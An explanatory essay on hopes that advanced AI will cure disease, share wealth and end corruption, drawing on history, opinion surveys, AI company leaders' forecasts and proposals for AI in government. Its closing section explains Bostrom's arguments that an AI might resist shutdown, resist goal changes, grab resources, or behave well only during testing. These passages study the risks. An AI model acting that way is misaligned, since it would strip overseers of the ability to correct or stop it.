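# Hopes that advanced AI will end corruption, want and disease, and the risks of expecting utopia from it

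## What people hope advanced AI will do, and how many hope it

Many people hope that advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines more capable than any yet built, will end troubles that every known society has lived with. Some hope for honest government, in which an AI with no use for bribes makes or checks the decisions that officials now sell. Some hope for wealth to be shared fairly, with machines producing so much that nobody goes without. The most common hope in surveys is for cures, especially for cancer and diseases of old age such as Alzheimer's.

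People often hold these hopes together, but fulfilling them would require quite different things. A cure is a discovery, and few people stand to lose by it. Sharing wealth fairly requires someone to decide who gets what, however much there is. Honest government would require officials to accept limits on their own power, or someone else to impose them. A person can consistently be confident about cures and gloomy about government, so we can infer little about one hope from a poll on the other.

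Corruption is usually defined as the abuse of entrusted power for private gain. Examples include a minister who steers a contract to a cousin and a clerk who wants cash for a permit. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, and making sure those aims are good. Engineers could achieve the first part without the second. For example, a system that faithfully served a corrupt minister would do what its user intended, but its aims would be bad.

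A utopian expectation is the belief that advanced AI will largely remove a basic human ill, such as corruption, poverty or disease, rather than reduce it. Expecting AI to shorten the search for new antibiotics is not utopian, but expecting it to nearly eliminate infectious disease by our grandchildren's time is. Most polling on the subject measures what people wish for, which is different from what they believe will happen.

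### Machine utopias before the AI companies

This expectation predates the computer. In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), a Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find strikes, poverty and political graft gone. Bellamy's remedy was a form of organisation rather than a device, in which the nation is the only employer, citizens work in an "industrial army" from the age of twenty-one to forty-five, and everyone shares the proceeds. The sleeper's host explains that human nature has not improved, but officials can no longer profit from misusing their power. No one had to design the change, because industry had been consolidating into ever larger firms and society needed only to go along with it. The book sold about 400,000 copies in the United States by 1897, according to the Massachusetts news magazine CommonWealth Beacon, and admirers founded at least 165 clubs to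 bring its scheme about. The clubs had vanished from American politics by about 1896. Bellamy's influence lasted longer abroad, and Clement Attlee told Bellamy's son that Britain's socialist government was "a child of the Bellamy idea".

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, moved the hope from the organisation of society to machine intelligence. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent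 machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

He attached a condition that people who quote him often drop: the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, traces what Good thought before and after. In 1962 Good had already listed the elimination of disease among the likely effects of intelligent machines, and had listed it as a source of trouble, because it would lead to overpopulation, just as efficient robots would lead to unemployment. In 1998, in a biographical note for an award, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction". International competition, he thought, would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. (The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, at first eager to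 hasten superintelligence, later made a similar turn.)

The best-known literary version of this hope is the American poet Richard Brautigan's *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* (1967), which offers no such argument for it. Brautigan imagined a "cybernetic meadow" in which computers look after people and animals, and people are "free of our labors". The Brautigan Archives put the first printing of the collection of the same name at 1,500 copies, all of them free. Critics have never agreed on whether Brautigan was sincere or mocking the idea. Some readers took him at his word, including a group of Californian programmers who ran an early public bulletin board in a Berkeley record shop in the 1970s and called themselves Loving Grace Cybernetics.

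Chile went as far as building something. Salvador Allende's socialist government, which came to power in 1970, had by the end of 1971 taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other leading industries, and it had no good way to manage them. The historian Eden Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, describes how Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, wrote to the British management theorist Stafford Beer for help. Beer's field was cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The system he designed had four parts:

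- a network of telex machines (typewriters that exchange messages over telephone lines) to carry production figures from the factories every day;
- statistical software, on the one mainframe computer the project could get, to pick out the figures that signalled trouble;
- a simulator on which officials could try out economic policies;
- an operations room where they would see the results and act.

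Beer hoped for a government in which expert knowledge, and not bureaucratic politics, would guide policy.

The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day. It let officials find out which roads were open and send fuel and raw materials where people most needed them, and Medina credits it with helping the government survive. Flores nonetheless came to doubt that technology could change the structure of Chilean society, because Cybersyn could do nothing about runaway inflation, falling copper prices, the lack of foreign credit or the threat of violence. Beer, by contrast, wanted to extend the system to distribution and consumption. Opposition critics called Cybersyn a new form of surveillance.

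The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the argument over Cybersyn. As Medina (2011) notes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, the Chileans never completely implemented the system, so we cannot learn from its history how well a finished version would have run an economy. Its history does show fairly clearly that better information helped the government move goods around during an emergency, but did not help it deal with opponents who wanted to remove it.

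### How many people share the hopes

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, has run two large studies of what people want from AI. The company sells the product it is asking about, so the way it phrased its questions deserves a close look.

For its Anthropic Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov question 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States in November and December 2025. YouGov drew them from its online panel, and the results are weighted to match the population by state, age, gender, education and race. Respondents chose three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's was the most popular, chosen by 48%, followed by helping people with disabilities at 36%. Two vaguer hopes, for technological progress and for an easier life, tied for third at 23%. That is only a little more than the 18% or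 so that each hope would have drawn if everyone had chosen at random (three picks out of 17).

Neither honest government nor a fair share of wealth is among those top four hopes. The hope for cures is clearly the most popular of the three, at least among Americans choosing from a list.

Anthropic also showed the same respondents 20 possible harms and asked them to flag every one that concerned them personally and rate how worried they were. Job loss worried 64%, people becoming unable to think for themselves worried 56%, and misinformation worried 52%. Anthropic warns that these figures are not comparable with those for hopes, so the 64% worried about job loss and the 48% who hoped for cures don't show that Americans fear for their jobs more than they hope for cures. Each person could choose only three hopes but could flag all 20 fears, and Anthropic counted people who were "somewhat worried"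 the same as those who were very worried.

Some respondents were both hopeful and worried. Since 48% and 64% add up to 112%, at least 12% must have put cures in their top three and also worried about job loss, and the true share is probably much higher.

People can hope AI will provide a cure and still distrust the companies that might supply it. Only 15% of respondents said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That was the lowest score of any institution on Anthropic's list, below state and local government (19%), the federal government and international bodies (20% each), and independent experts (43%). About 71% wanted government to have a role in developing and regulating AI.

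The survey's weak point is that people chose from a ready-made list, which included ideas they might not have come up with themselves. "Curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's" is easy to favour, and people can tick it without believing it will happen. Anthropic's interest in the results is less of a concern, because an outside firm did the fieldwork and a company trying to flatter itself would hardly have publicised the 15%.

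Anthropic's other study, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, let people answer in their own words. During one week of December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. It asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, then asked follow-up questions to learn the reasons for their answers. Someone who began with automating e-mail might end up talking about time with family. Claude then classified each person under a single main hope.

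Under that procedure, 9.4% of the users, or about 7,600 people, chiefly wanted what Anthropic calls societal transformation, which means using AI against problems such as poverty, disease, climate change or inequality. It ranked sixth of nine categories. Doing better work was the most common hope (18.8%), followed by personal growth and wellbeing (13.7%), help with managing daily life (13.5%), free time (11.1%) and financial independence (9.7%).

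The 9.4% of users in this category mostly talked about medicine. They wanted earlier detection of cancer, faster drug discovery and care that more people could get, often because of a death in the family, a chronic illness of their own, or a relative's late or wrong diagnosis. One Polish software engineer hoped that AI would speed up a cure for a daughter's neural disorder. Education came second, particularly in poorer countries, where interviewees mentioned the shortage of teachers and the price of private tutors. Some of this group wanted AI to help repair broken institutions, which is the closest the interviews come to the hope for honest government. Other pollsters have asked directly whether people would prefer an AI to their elected representatives.

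People mentioned money more often as a private matter. Those who wanted financial independence hoped for an income, a business or investments of their own. An entrepreneur in Nigeria with no savings thought that using AI well might help break the cycle of living hand to mouth, but said this still depended on the person using it. Anthropic was right to count the hope of getting out of poverty separately from the hope that AI will abolish it.

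The survey figure of nearly half of people wanting AI to cure disease and the interview figure of fewer than a tenth can both be right. Survey respondents had three choices and could use one for cures without giving up much. Each interviewee was counted under only one hope, so a person who cared most about work and next most about cancer research appears under work. The magic-wand question also ended with the words "for you", which invites a personal answer. The sorting could lower the interview figure too, because a patient who wanted help with their own health would be placed under personal growth and wellbeing.

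The survey and the interviews also drew on different groups of people. The survey sampled the American public, including people who never use AI. The interviewees were active users around the world who had accepted an invitation to talk to a chatbot about AI, and they answered questions about their hopes before any about their worries. Users do not represent the general public well. In Anthropic's own American survey, 54% of those who used AI every day at work worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who did not use it at all. The interviews produced the smaller number even though enthusiasts might be expected to have grander hopes, which suggests that the form of the question mattered more than the choice of people.

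The 48% is best read as a measure of how widely people would welcome cures from AI, and the 9.4% as a rough measure of how many users put changing society first. Neither figure shows how many people expect utopia, since nobody in either study had to say whether AI would end a disease or only make some progress against it.

In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation that does not sell AI, asked adults in 25 countries how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the results as medians, the middle values when the countries are ranked. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The excited outnumbered the concerned in only two countries, Israel (29% to 21%) and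 South Korea (22% to 16%). In the United States, 50% were more concerned and 10% were more excited. Views differed greatly by age in some countries. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over.

Pew asked about AI in daily life, so a person who longs for a cure for Alzheimer's could reasonably answer that they are more worried than excited because of the chatbots in their children's school. The result does show that only a minority look forward to AI with few reservations. The largest group felt both worried and excited.

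American opinion has since become slightly more negative. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center found 52% of US adults more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% more excited than concerned. Young adults have also grown more worried and less excited, according to Pew's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb*. Results abroad vary by pollster. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), from the polling company Gallup, reports that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, although worry is high in the West. The contrast with Pew may partly reflect that large middle group, who can be counted on either side depending on how a pollster words the choice.

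Recent evidence suggests less hope about wealth. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports another Pew survey, also of 37 countries, in which people were pessimistic about AI's effects on jobs and economic inequality. Pew's question, unlike Anthropic's, was about expectations, and the answers conflict with the idea that AI will bring everyone a fair share. Pessimism about jobs was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

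Anthropic's interviews show a similar divide, with users in Africa, South America and much of Asia more positive about AI than those in Europe or the United States. Anthropic suggests that people in emerging economies tend to see a new technology as a way to get ahead. It also suggests that losing a job to AI feels abstract where AI has not yet visibly entered daily work.

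## The case that AI will cure, enrich and govern honestly

The most detailed accounts of how AI would cure disease come from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who all lead companies that build AI. They stand to gain if the public believes them, so their reasoning needs checking, but they could still be right. Roughly, they argue that a shortage of intelligence limits how much people can get of most things they want, and that AI will soon make intelligence abundant.

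The hope for honest government rests on a different argument and has different advocates, including a physicist and several people who have run software as a candidate in elections. They start from the premise that a machine has no relatives to employ, no debts to pay off and no use for a bribe.

### Intelligence as the scarce input

The most careful version of the first argument is in Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, who formerly worked in biology and neuroscience, begins by describing "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could use a computer as a remote worker does and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. It would have no body, but it could direct laboratory equipment or people. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".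 He thought it might arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he asked what would happen in the five to ten years after it did.

Amodei rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days, because somebody would still have to build the hardware and wait for the experiments. He finds it just as implausible that data and social resistance limit progress so much that the AI would add very little. He can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very able people would solve faster.

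To get something more exact, he borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. An air force with plenty of pilots and too few planes gains almost nothing from another pilot. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence: how much would being smarter help with this task, and what would run short first? He lists five things that could hold a very intelligent AI back:

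- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them, so cleverer physicists might not get much further without a bigger accelerator.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, and a huge increase in computing power lets us predict only slightly further ahead.
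- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow down many things that would work technically.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a computation needs a minimum of energy.

Amodei expects these limits to slow AI's progress heavily at first and less over time, because an intelligent AI could look for ways around them. For example, it might develop experiments on cells to replace slow experiments on animals. The only limit it could never get around is the laws of physics. His disagreement with sceptics is therefore largely about how long it would take to get around the others. The list also makes the hope easier to test, since we can ask which of the five limits is holding up progress on a particular problem.

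### A century of medicine in ten years

Biology faces at least three of these limits. Experiments are slow, clean data are rare, and the body's chemistry is so interconnected that it is hard to change one part predictably. Many biologists conclude that AI can improve their analysis but not the data itself. Amodei replies that powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments, having robots or people run them, and inventing new ways to measure.

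Amodei thinks roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Examples are CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, and the mRNA vaccines used against COVID-19. His main estimate is that if powerful AI made such discoveries ten times as often, biology would advance as much in five to ten years as human biologists would otherwise have advanced it in 50 to 100. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

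The argument depends on the factor of ten, a guess that Amodei supports with indirect evidence. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or waiting. Many discoveries also come late. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes with it. Successful projects also often started small, with little money or support. Amodei adds that most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at the same time. He doubts that the speed-up could reach a hundredfold, because some steps must follow others and experiments take time.

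This evidence also fits explanations other than Amodei's. Scientists who have made one discovery find it easier to get money and talented students for the next, so repeated success need not mean that talent is the bottleneck. Biologists may also have lacked some other tool or finding during those 25 years, in which case extra geniuses in 1990 would have helped less than Amodei supposes.

He forecasts that in a compressed century, doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness. Cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95% or more. People might live to about 150. He says he has no rigorous method for this list and that it will almost certainly prove wrong in its details.

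We can check the cancer forecast against the trend he cites. Death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year, and Amodei infers that we are on course to eliminate most cancer this century anyway. A fall of 2% a year adds up to 64% after 50 years and 87% after 100. It would take almost 150 years to reach 95%. So compressing the existing trend gets most of the way to his figure, and the remainder has to come from discoveries that beat the trend. (He does say that cancer is probably the hardest of these diseases to eliminate completely, and that some rare forms may persist.)

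The forecast for lifespan has weaker support. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, but most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially among children, as Amodei acknowledges. The gain is weak evidence that lifespan can double again, because saving children from infections offers little guidance on how to keep a 110-year-old alive.

History gives the hope for cures some solid support. In 1900 infectious disease caused about a third of all deaths in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), and medicine had no reliable cure for bacterial infection. Predicting then that penicillin would make most such infections curable would have sounded utopian.

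One objection is that new drugs need years of human trials, however fast AI designs them. Amodei blames much of the delay on weak drugs. The average new cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need a very large trial to tell so small a benefit from chance. The number of patients required rises roughly with the inverse square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators also move faster when a treatment clearly works, as when they approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months. This argument is good for effectiveness but weaker for rare side effects, which show up only after many people have taken a drug, and for treatments against ageing, whose results may take decades to appear. Amodei hopes that better experiments on cells and animals, or simulations, will shorten the wait.

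### Why Amodei is less sure about wealth and government

Amodei becomes less confident as he moves from medicine to economics and politics, where people are a larger part of the problem. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He is most hopeful about single-dose vaccines and about diseases that can be eliminated by a central campaign, as smallpox was.

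In what he calls a dream scenario for the wider economy, poor countries would grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. The best precedent is growth of about 10% a year, which several East Asian economies managed in the late twentieth century. He writes that sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present income per head in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 a head, growth of 20% a year gives roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure was about $13,000 when he wrote, so reaching it would take the full ten years even at that rate.

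He does not want governments to hand economic policy over to an AI, and he doubts that one could plan a whole economy. He also does not claim that AI would end corruption. He gives corruption as one reason his hopes for poor countries might fail, because it makes people poorer, poverty leads to more corruption, and any plan that AI produces has to deal with both.

He is even more doubtful about peace and democracy. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours them as he thinks it favours health, because both sides in a political conflict can use it. AI will probably improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats need. He hopes that democracies will get powerful AI first and use the lead well, but warns that this is not guaranteed and perhaps not even likely. He suspects that a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everybody) would be only a small part of the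 solution for sharing wealth within rich countries once AI does most of the work, and that no one has yet worked out the rest.

These doubts follow from the limits he lists himself, which is a point in the essay's favour. Extra intelligence helps most where nobody is using intelligence to resist it, and officials who take kickbacks can use AI too.

### What Amodei has said since

Amodei's hopes are partly personal. Fortune (2025) reports that his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% only three or four years later. For that reason, he considers delay harmful.

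Amodei has kept the forecast but become more worried about whether the conditions for it will be met. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January, describes his earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. That month Fortune (2026) reviewed his forecasting record. Early in 2025 he had predicted that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. This proved largely true inside Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was 20% to 40%. The mistake is relevant to his medical forecasts because he was right about what AI could do but wrong about how quickly others would use it.

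By June 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI was probably close. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that if AI kept improving with computing power as it had for a decade, the country of geniuses was likely to arrive in another year or two. The essay gives more practical advice on sharing wealth than his 2024 essay did. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called for wage insurance, tax incentives for firms that keep their staff and possibly a universal basic income or an investment account for every citizen. He also wanted the American drug regulator to speed up its approval of drugs discovered by AI.

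In an August post, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), he conceded that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He thought most people now find the promise to cure cancer deceptive. He added that only curing it would win back their trust, a remark Fortune (2026) also reported.

A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) again wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and then argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported the forecast alongside news that Claude had discovered a molecular machine that might offer a new way to edit genes. The compressed century depends on discoveries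 of this type, although this one is a long way from a treatment.

The 2024 forecast counted five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, but the September 2026 version counted from the time it was made. If powerful AI was a year or two away, as he estimated in June, the 2024 version gives roughly 2032 to 2038, compared with 2031 to 2036 for the September version. The difference is small for such a rough guess, but anyone checking the forecast later will need to know which version they are checking.

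### Hassabis and the end of disease

Hassabis has gone further than Amodei, speaking of curing all diseases rather than "most". He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequence, and he also runs Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind that designs drugs. In April 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that the end of disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not", as quoted in Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025). VentureBeat quotes a more cautious remark from the same interview, that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with AI's help, but headlines mostly used the ten-year estimate.

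Hassabis said in CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* that designing one drug takes on average ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the years to months or even weeks. His best evidence is AlphaFold, which predicted the structures of 200 million proteins in one year, when working out a single structure could take years. But the usual ten-year figure for a new drug includes testing it on people, so faster design would shorten only part of it, and knowing a protein's shape does not show which protein a drug should target. Hassabis also spoke of "radical abundance", meaning an end to scarcity, but did not set out a plan for who would get what.

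Hassabis's later statements are more specific about the work that remains. In February 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that simulation could make drug discovery 1,000 times more efficient. He expected a golden era of discovery in 10 or 15 years and hoped to have cancer drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2026. On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion and had good results from tests before human trials, but Hassabis still spoke of moving the first drugs "towards clinical trials".

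Hassabis is still as excited about AI in general. In a June 2026 conversation published by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), he said that human-level AI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. In December, just after handing over the daily running of DeepMind to become its chairman, he spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A Chinese account of the talk, Huxiu's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), lists a shortage of drug data and the length of clinical trials as obstacles to AI medicine. Both are on Amodei's list of limits. Hassabis has not withdrawn the forecast of April 2025, but he now gives more attention to why it might be late.

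He also thinks AI still lacks originality. In December he said, much as he had in 2025, that it cannot yet propose a hypothesis as new and deep as the great conjectures of mathematics. This would be a serious problem for Amodei's tenfold speed-up if the big discoveries in biology need ideas of that kind. It matters less if many of them are like CRISPR, where the facts were already known and someone had to see a use for them.

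### Altman's plan for sharing the wealth

Altman's March 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, proposed a way to decide who gets what. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which has made computing steadily cheaper. Altman argued that AI could lower prices in general in a similar way, because labour is the main cost at many stages of making things. If robots can build a house on land you own, using solar power and materials they mine and refine nearby, the house costs little more than renting the robots. If other robots make those robots, the rent falls too. AI doctors and teachers would also make medicine and education cheap.

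But cheap labour also means low wages. In *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, a discussion of the essay between Altman and the tax economist William Gale held by the research organisation GovAI, the host said that advanced AI might push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. A government that mostly taxes wages would then lose revenue just when more people needed support. Altman therefore proposed taxing companies and land, which would still be valuable. Each year, large companies would pay about 2.5% of their market value in shares, and owners of private land would pay about 2.5% of its value in cash. An American Equity Fund would distribute the shares and cash to adult citizens, and Altman estimated that within a decade each could receive about $13,500 a year.

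A couple who owned land worth $200,000 would pay $5,000 in land tax and receive $27,000. Paying about 260 million American adults $13,500 each would cost around $3.5 trillion a year. Raising that much at a rate of 2.5% requires companies and land worth about $140 trillion, so the plan relies on their value growing a great deal, as Altman expected it to with AI. After ten years of the tax on shares, the original shareholders would have given up more than a fifth of every large company.

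Altman's plan is more concrete than anything Amodei or Hassabis has said about wealth. But even if his economic reasoning is correct, the payments may never arrive, because a legislature would have to pass the taxes over the objections of some very rich companies and landowners, and then keep them in force.

In 2025 Altman was still suggesting versions of a basic income funded by AI. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 proposes a national fund that would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. As in the 2021 plan, people would receive income as part-owners, but some of the starting capital would now come from AI companies. In the same article Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, argues that AI will shift income heavily from workers to owners of capital and could automate 80% of today's jobs by 2030. If he is even half right,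 the ownership of AI will matter more to most people than how much it produces.

The three men's combined case depends on several conditions. Powerful AI must arrive soon and do roughly what its makers intend. A shortage of talent must be delaying cures more than a shortage of data or time. The cures must then get through trials and reach patients who cannot pay much. For AI to enrich people, it must make the necessities of life cheaper, including those that robots cannot manufacture, such as land, and governments must be willing and able to tax those who gain most.

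### A ruler that nobody can bribe

Corruption requires an official who wants something and has the discretion to favour one person over another. It is much easier when outsiders cannot check the official's reasons. The argument for using AI in government is that it could help with all three problems.

Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* sets out, then criticises, the argument that human politicians can be corrupt, tired, ignorant or dishonest, while automated ones do not get tired and are "hard to bribe". Software running a permit office would lack some motives for corruption, since it has no relatives looking for contracts and does not need campaign money or a well-paid job after leaving office.

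Favouritism is harder to remove, because lawmakers cannot foresee every case. Laws therefore use vague phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment", and the people who interpret them may be biased. Ordinary computer programs could not interpret such phrases. Amodei argues that AI is the first technology that can make broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable way. In principle, a minister's friend and a stranger who submitted the same application would get the same answer.

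An AI might also be easier to inspect than a human official. An auditor could submit one application a thousand times, changing only the applicant's surname, and count how often the decision changed. A human clerk would soon notice the repetition. Amodei hopes that researchers will also learn to look inside a model and find hidden biases directly, which nobody can do with a judge. He wants AI to work alongside judges rather than replace them, watch for violations of people's rights and help citizens get the benefits they are legally entitled to. He describes these ideas as vague and possibly "unrealistically utopian".

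Other people have proposed letting AI make decisions as well as give advice. César Hidalgo, a physicist, suggested in a 2018 TED talk that every citizen should have a personal software agent. You would train yours by answering questions and sharing data about yourself. It would learn your political views and negotiate with everybody else's agents to write and approve laws. Hidalgo thinks this could reduce or even replace the role of politicians. Many people regard elected representatives as a stopgap for countries too large for all citizens to meet and vote, and software agents would make direct democracy practical at that size.

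Hidalgo's scheme would fight corruption by forcing lobbyists, who can now try to buy a few hundred legislators, to win over millions of separate agents. Lechterman objects mainly that the laws might be worse. Good politicians know how to find experts, strike bargains and exercise moral judgement, and agents that faithfully reproduced our opinions might do none of this well. The scheme would also leave out public debate, in which people sometimes discover that their first opinion was mistaken. And it might favour citizens with the education and spare time to train their agents carefully.

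### AI candidates and the appeal against elites

People first tried to put software into office through elections. Silvija Vuković, writing for the political science blog The Loop, traces these attempts to SAM, a virtual politician that Nick Gerritsen created in New Zealand in 2017 and presented as a neutral representative of all New Zealanders. In Russia's 2018 presidential election, promoters of Alisa, a chatbot from the Russian technology company Yandex, put it forward as a challenger to Vladimir Putin. Albania has since given an AI system called Diella the title of minister.

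The most serious of these campaigns took place the same year in Tama, a city in western Tokyo. Michihito Matsuda entered a humanoid robot in the race for mayor and acted as its human proxy. He promised that the AI would collect residents' opinions and requests, analyse them and design policies to benefit the majority. He presented this as a new kind of direct democracy. Eventually, he said, AI would detect the political will of every person in a country in real time and elections would become unnecessary. The robot did not win, and Lechterman notes that no such candidate had yet succeeded anywhere, so we have no record of one in office to examine. (Denmark's Synthetic Party, which an artists' collective registered in 2022 under a chatbot called Leader Lars, is closer to an art project.)

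Matsuda's campaign depended on contempt for human politicians as well as faith in machines. He called humans corrupt and "stupid". Vuković sees in this the basic populist story, in which a corrupt elite has cheated a good people. A chatbot suits that story because it has no political past, it can talk to every voter individually at any hour, and its makers can present themselves as honest outsiders. They can also present it as an expert that relies on data, a claim most populists cannot make about themselves.

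In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, which Lechterman cites, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Vuković thinks this would be a mistake, because the people who write the software and choose the data have opinions of their own. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned racist language from Twitter users in less than a day in 2016, and researchers found that ChatGPT's answers leaned to the left. Neither example involves bribery, but both suggest that a machine without personal interests can still favour one side.

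Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI that has read everything in digital form and governs by its own judgement about justice, consulting citizens' preferences but not bound to follow them. If it produced better laws than any parliament, people who value democracy only for its results would have to accept it, and Lechterman thinks they would even have a duty to install it. People who value democracy because it gives nobody a higher rank than anyone else might also have trouble objecting, since the algocrat would not live among us as a privileged class. He thinks the best remaining objection is that we would feel like strangers in a society whose laws we had not made. He leaves open how much this should count against a large reduction in injustice, and many victims of corrupt government might reasonably decide that it should count for little.

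The argument from impartiality is strong if its premises hold, and they are demanding:

- The people who build, train and operate the system must be unable to turn it to their own advantage. Otherwise someone who wants a favour can bribe them instead.
- The rule that the machine applies to everyone must be a fair one. A biased rule does more harm when a machine applies it without exception.
- Auditors must have access to the system and be independent of those who run it, and someone must have the power to act on what they find.
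- Officials who profit from the present arrangement must allow the system to be installed, give it truthful information and carry out its decisions.

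## The case that a good outcome has to be engineered

Those four conditions all concern people. Many alignment researchers would add a fifth, that the AI itself must actually pursue honest government and not something that only looked like it during testing. They think AI could bring most of what people hope for, but not by default.

These researchers often share the hopes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he would prefer the "diametric opposite" of the rule that people age, weaken and die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks people might, with deliberate effort, build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but that it would probably be easier to build one that values nothing except calculating the digits of pi.

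### Why a cleverer machine need not be a kinder one

People tend to associate great intelligence with wisdom, so it is natural to expect that a mind far better than ours would see through greed and cruelty. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that we cannot count on this. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. (Orthogonal lines are at right angles, so moving along one takes you no distance along the other.)

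Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A planner searches for actions that lead to its goal, and it can search in the same way whether the goal is to cure malaria or to count the grains of sand on a beach. Getting better at searching does not change the goal. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

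Bostrom argues that even if there are moral truths, a very clever mind might not discover them and act on them. It could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp those truths. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but such a man could still be extremely good at planning.

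The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones companies are likely to build. Companies train today's models on human writing and then on human approval, so the models' goals are hardly a random draw from all possible goals. Bostrom's argument shows that we can't rely on intelligence alone to make AI good, but the way people train it still might.

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why a wrong goal could be dangerous even if it sounds harmless. Very different goals give a system reason to take some of the same intermediate steps. A system built to cure cancer can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has reasons to stop people changing its goal and to get more computers, money and laboratories. A modest goal may not prevent this. Bostrom imagines a machine that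 has to make only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued.

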